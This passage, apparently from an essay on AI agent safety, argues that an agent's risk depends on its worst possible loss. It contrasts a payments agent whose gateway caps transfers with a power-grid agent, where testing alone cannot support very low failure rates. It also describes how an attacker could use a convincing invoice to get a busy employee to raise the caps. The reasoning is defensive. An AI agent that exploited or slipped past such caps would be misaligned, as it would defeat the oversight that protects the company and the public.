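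Which side is right about a given use depends largely on the size of the worst possible loss. The accounts agent's gateway can cap each payment at 10,000 euros and the day's total at, say, 30,000. Within those caps the company can tolerate some failures, and a few thousand tests provide useful evidence. An agent that controls part of a power grid could cause a blackout with one wrong action. If the operator will accept at most one such failure in ten million actions, supporting that rate by testing alone would take about 30 million independent actions without a failure, and even those wouldn't cover an attacker who adapts. For such uses, AI Now's conclusion is better supported unless a separate system makes the dangerous action impossible.

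For the accounts agent, its rule goes further than the demonstration justifies, but the warning about human approval still applies. If employees can raise the caps for urgent large invoices, an attacker needs only to send a busy employee a convincing invoice. The gateway should therefore enforce the caps without exceptions, and people should pay larger invoices outside the agent.
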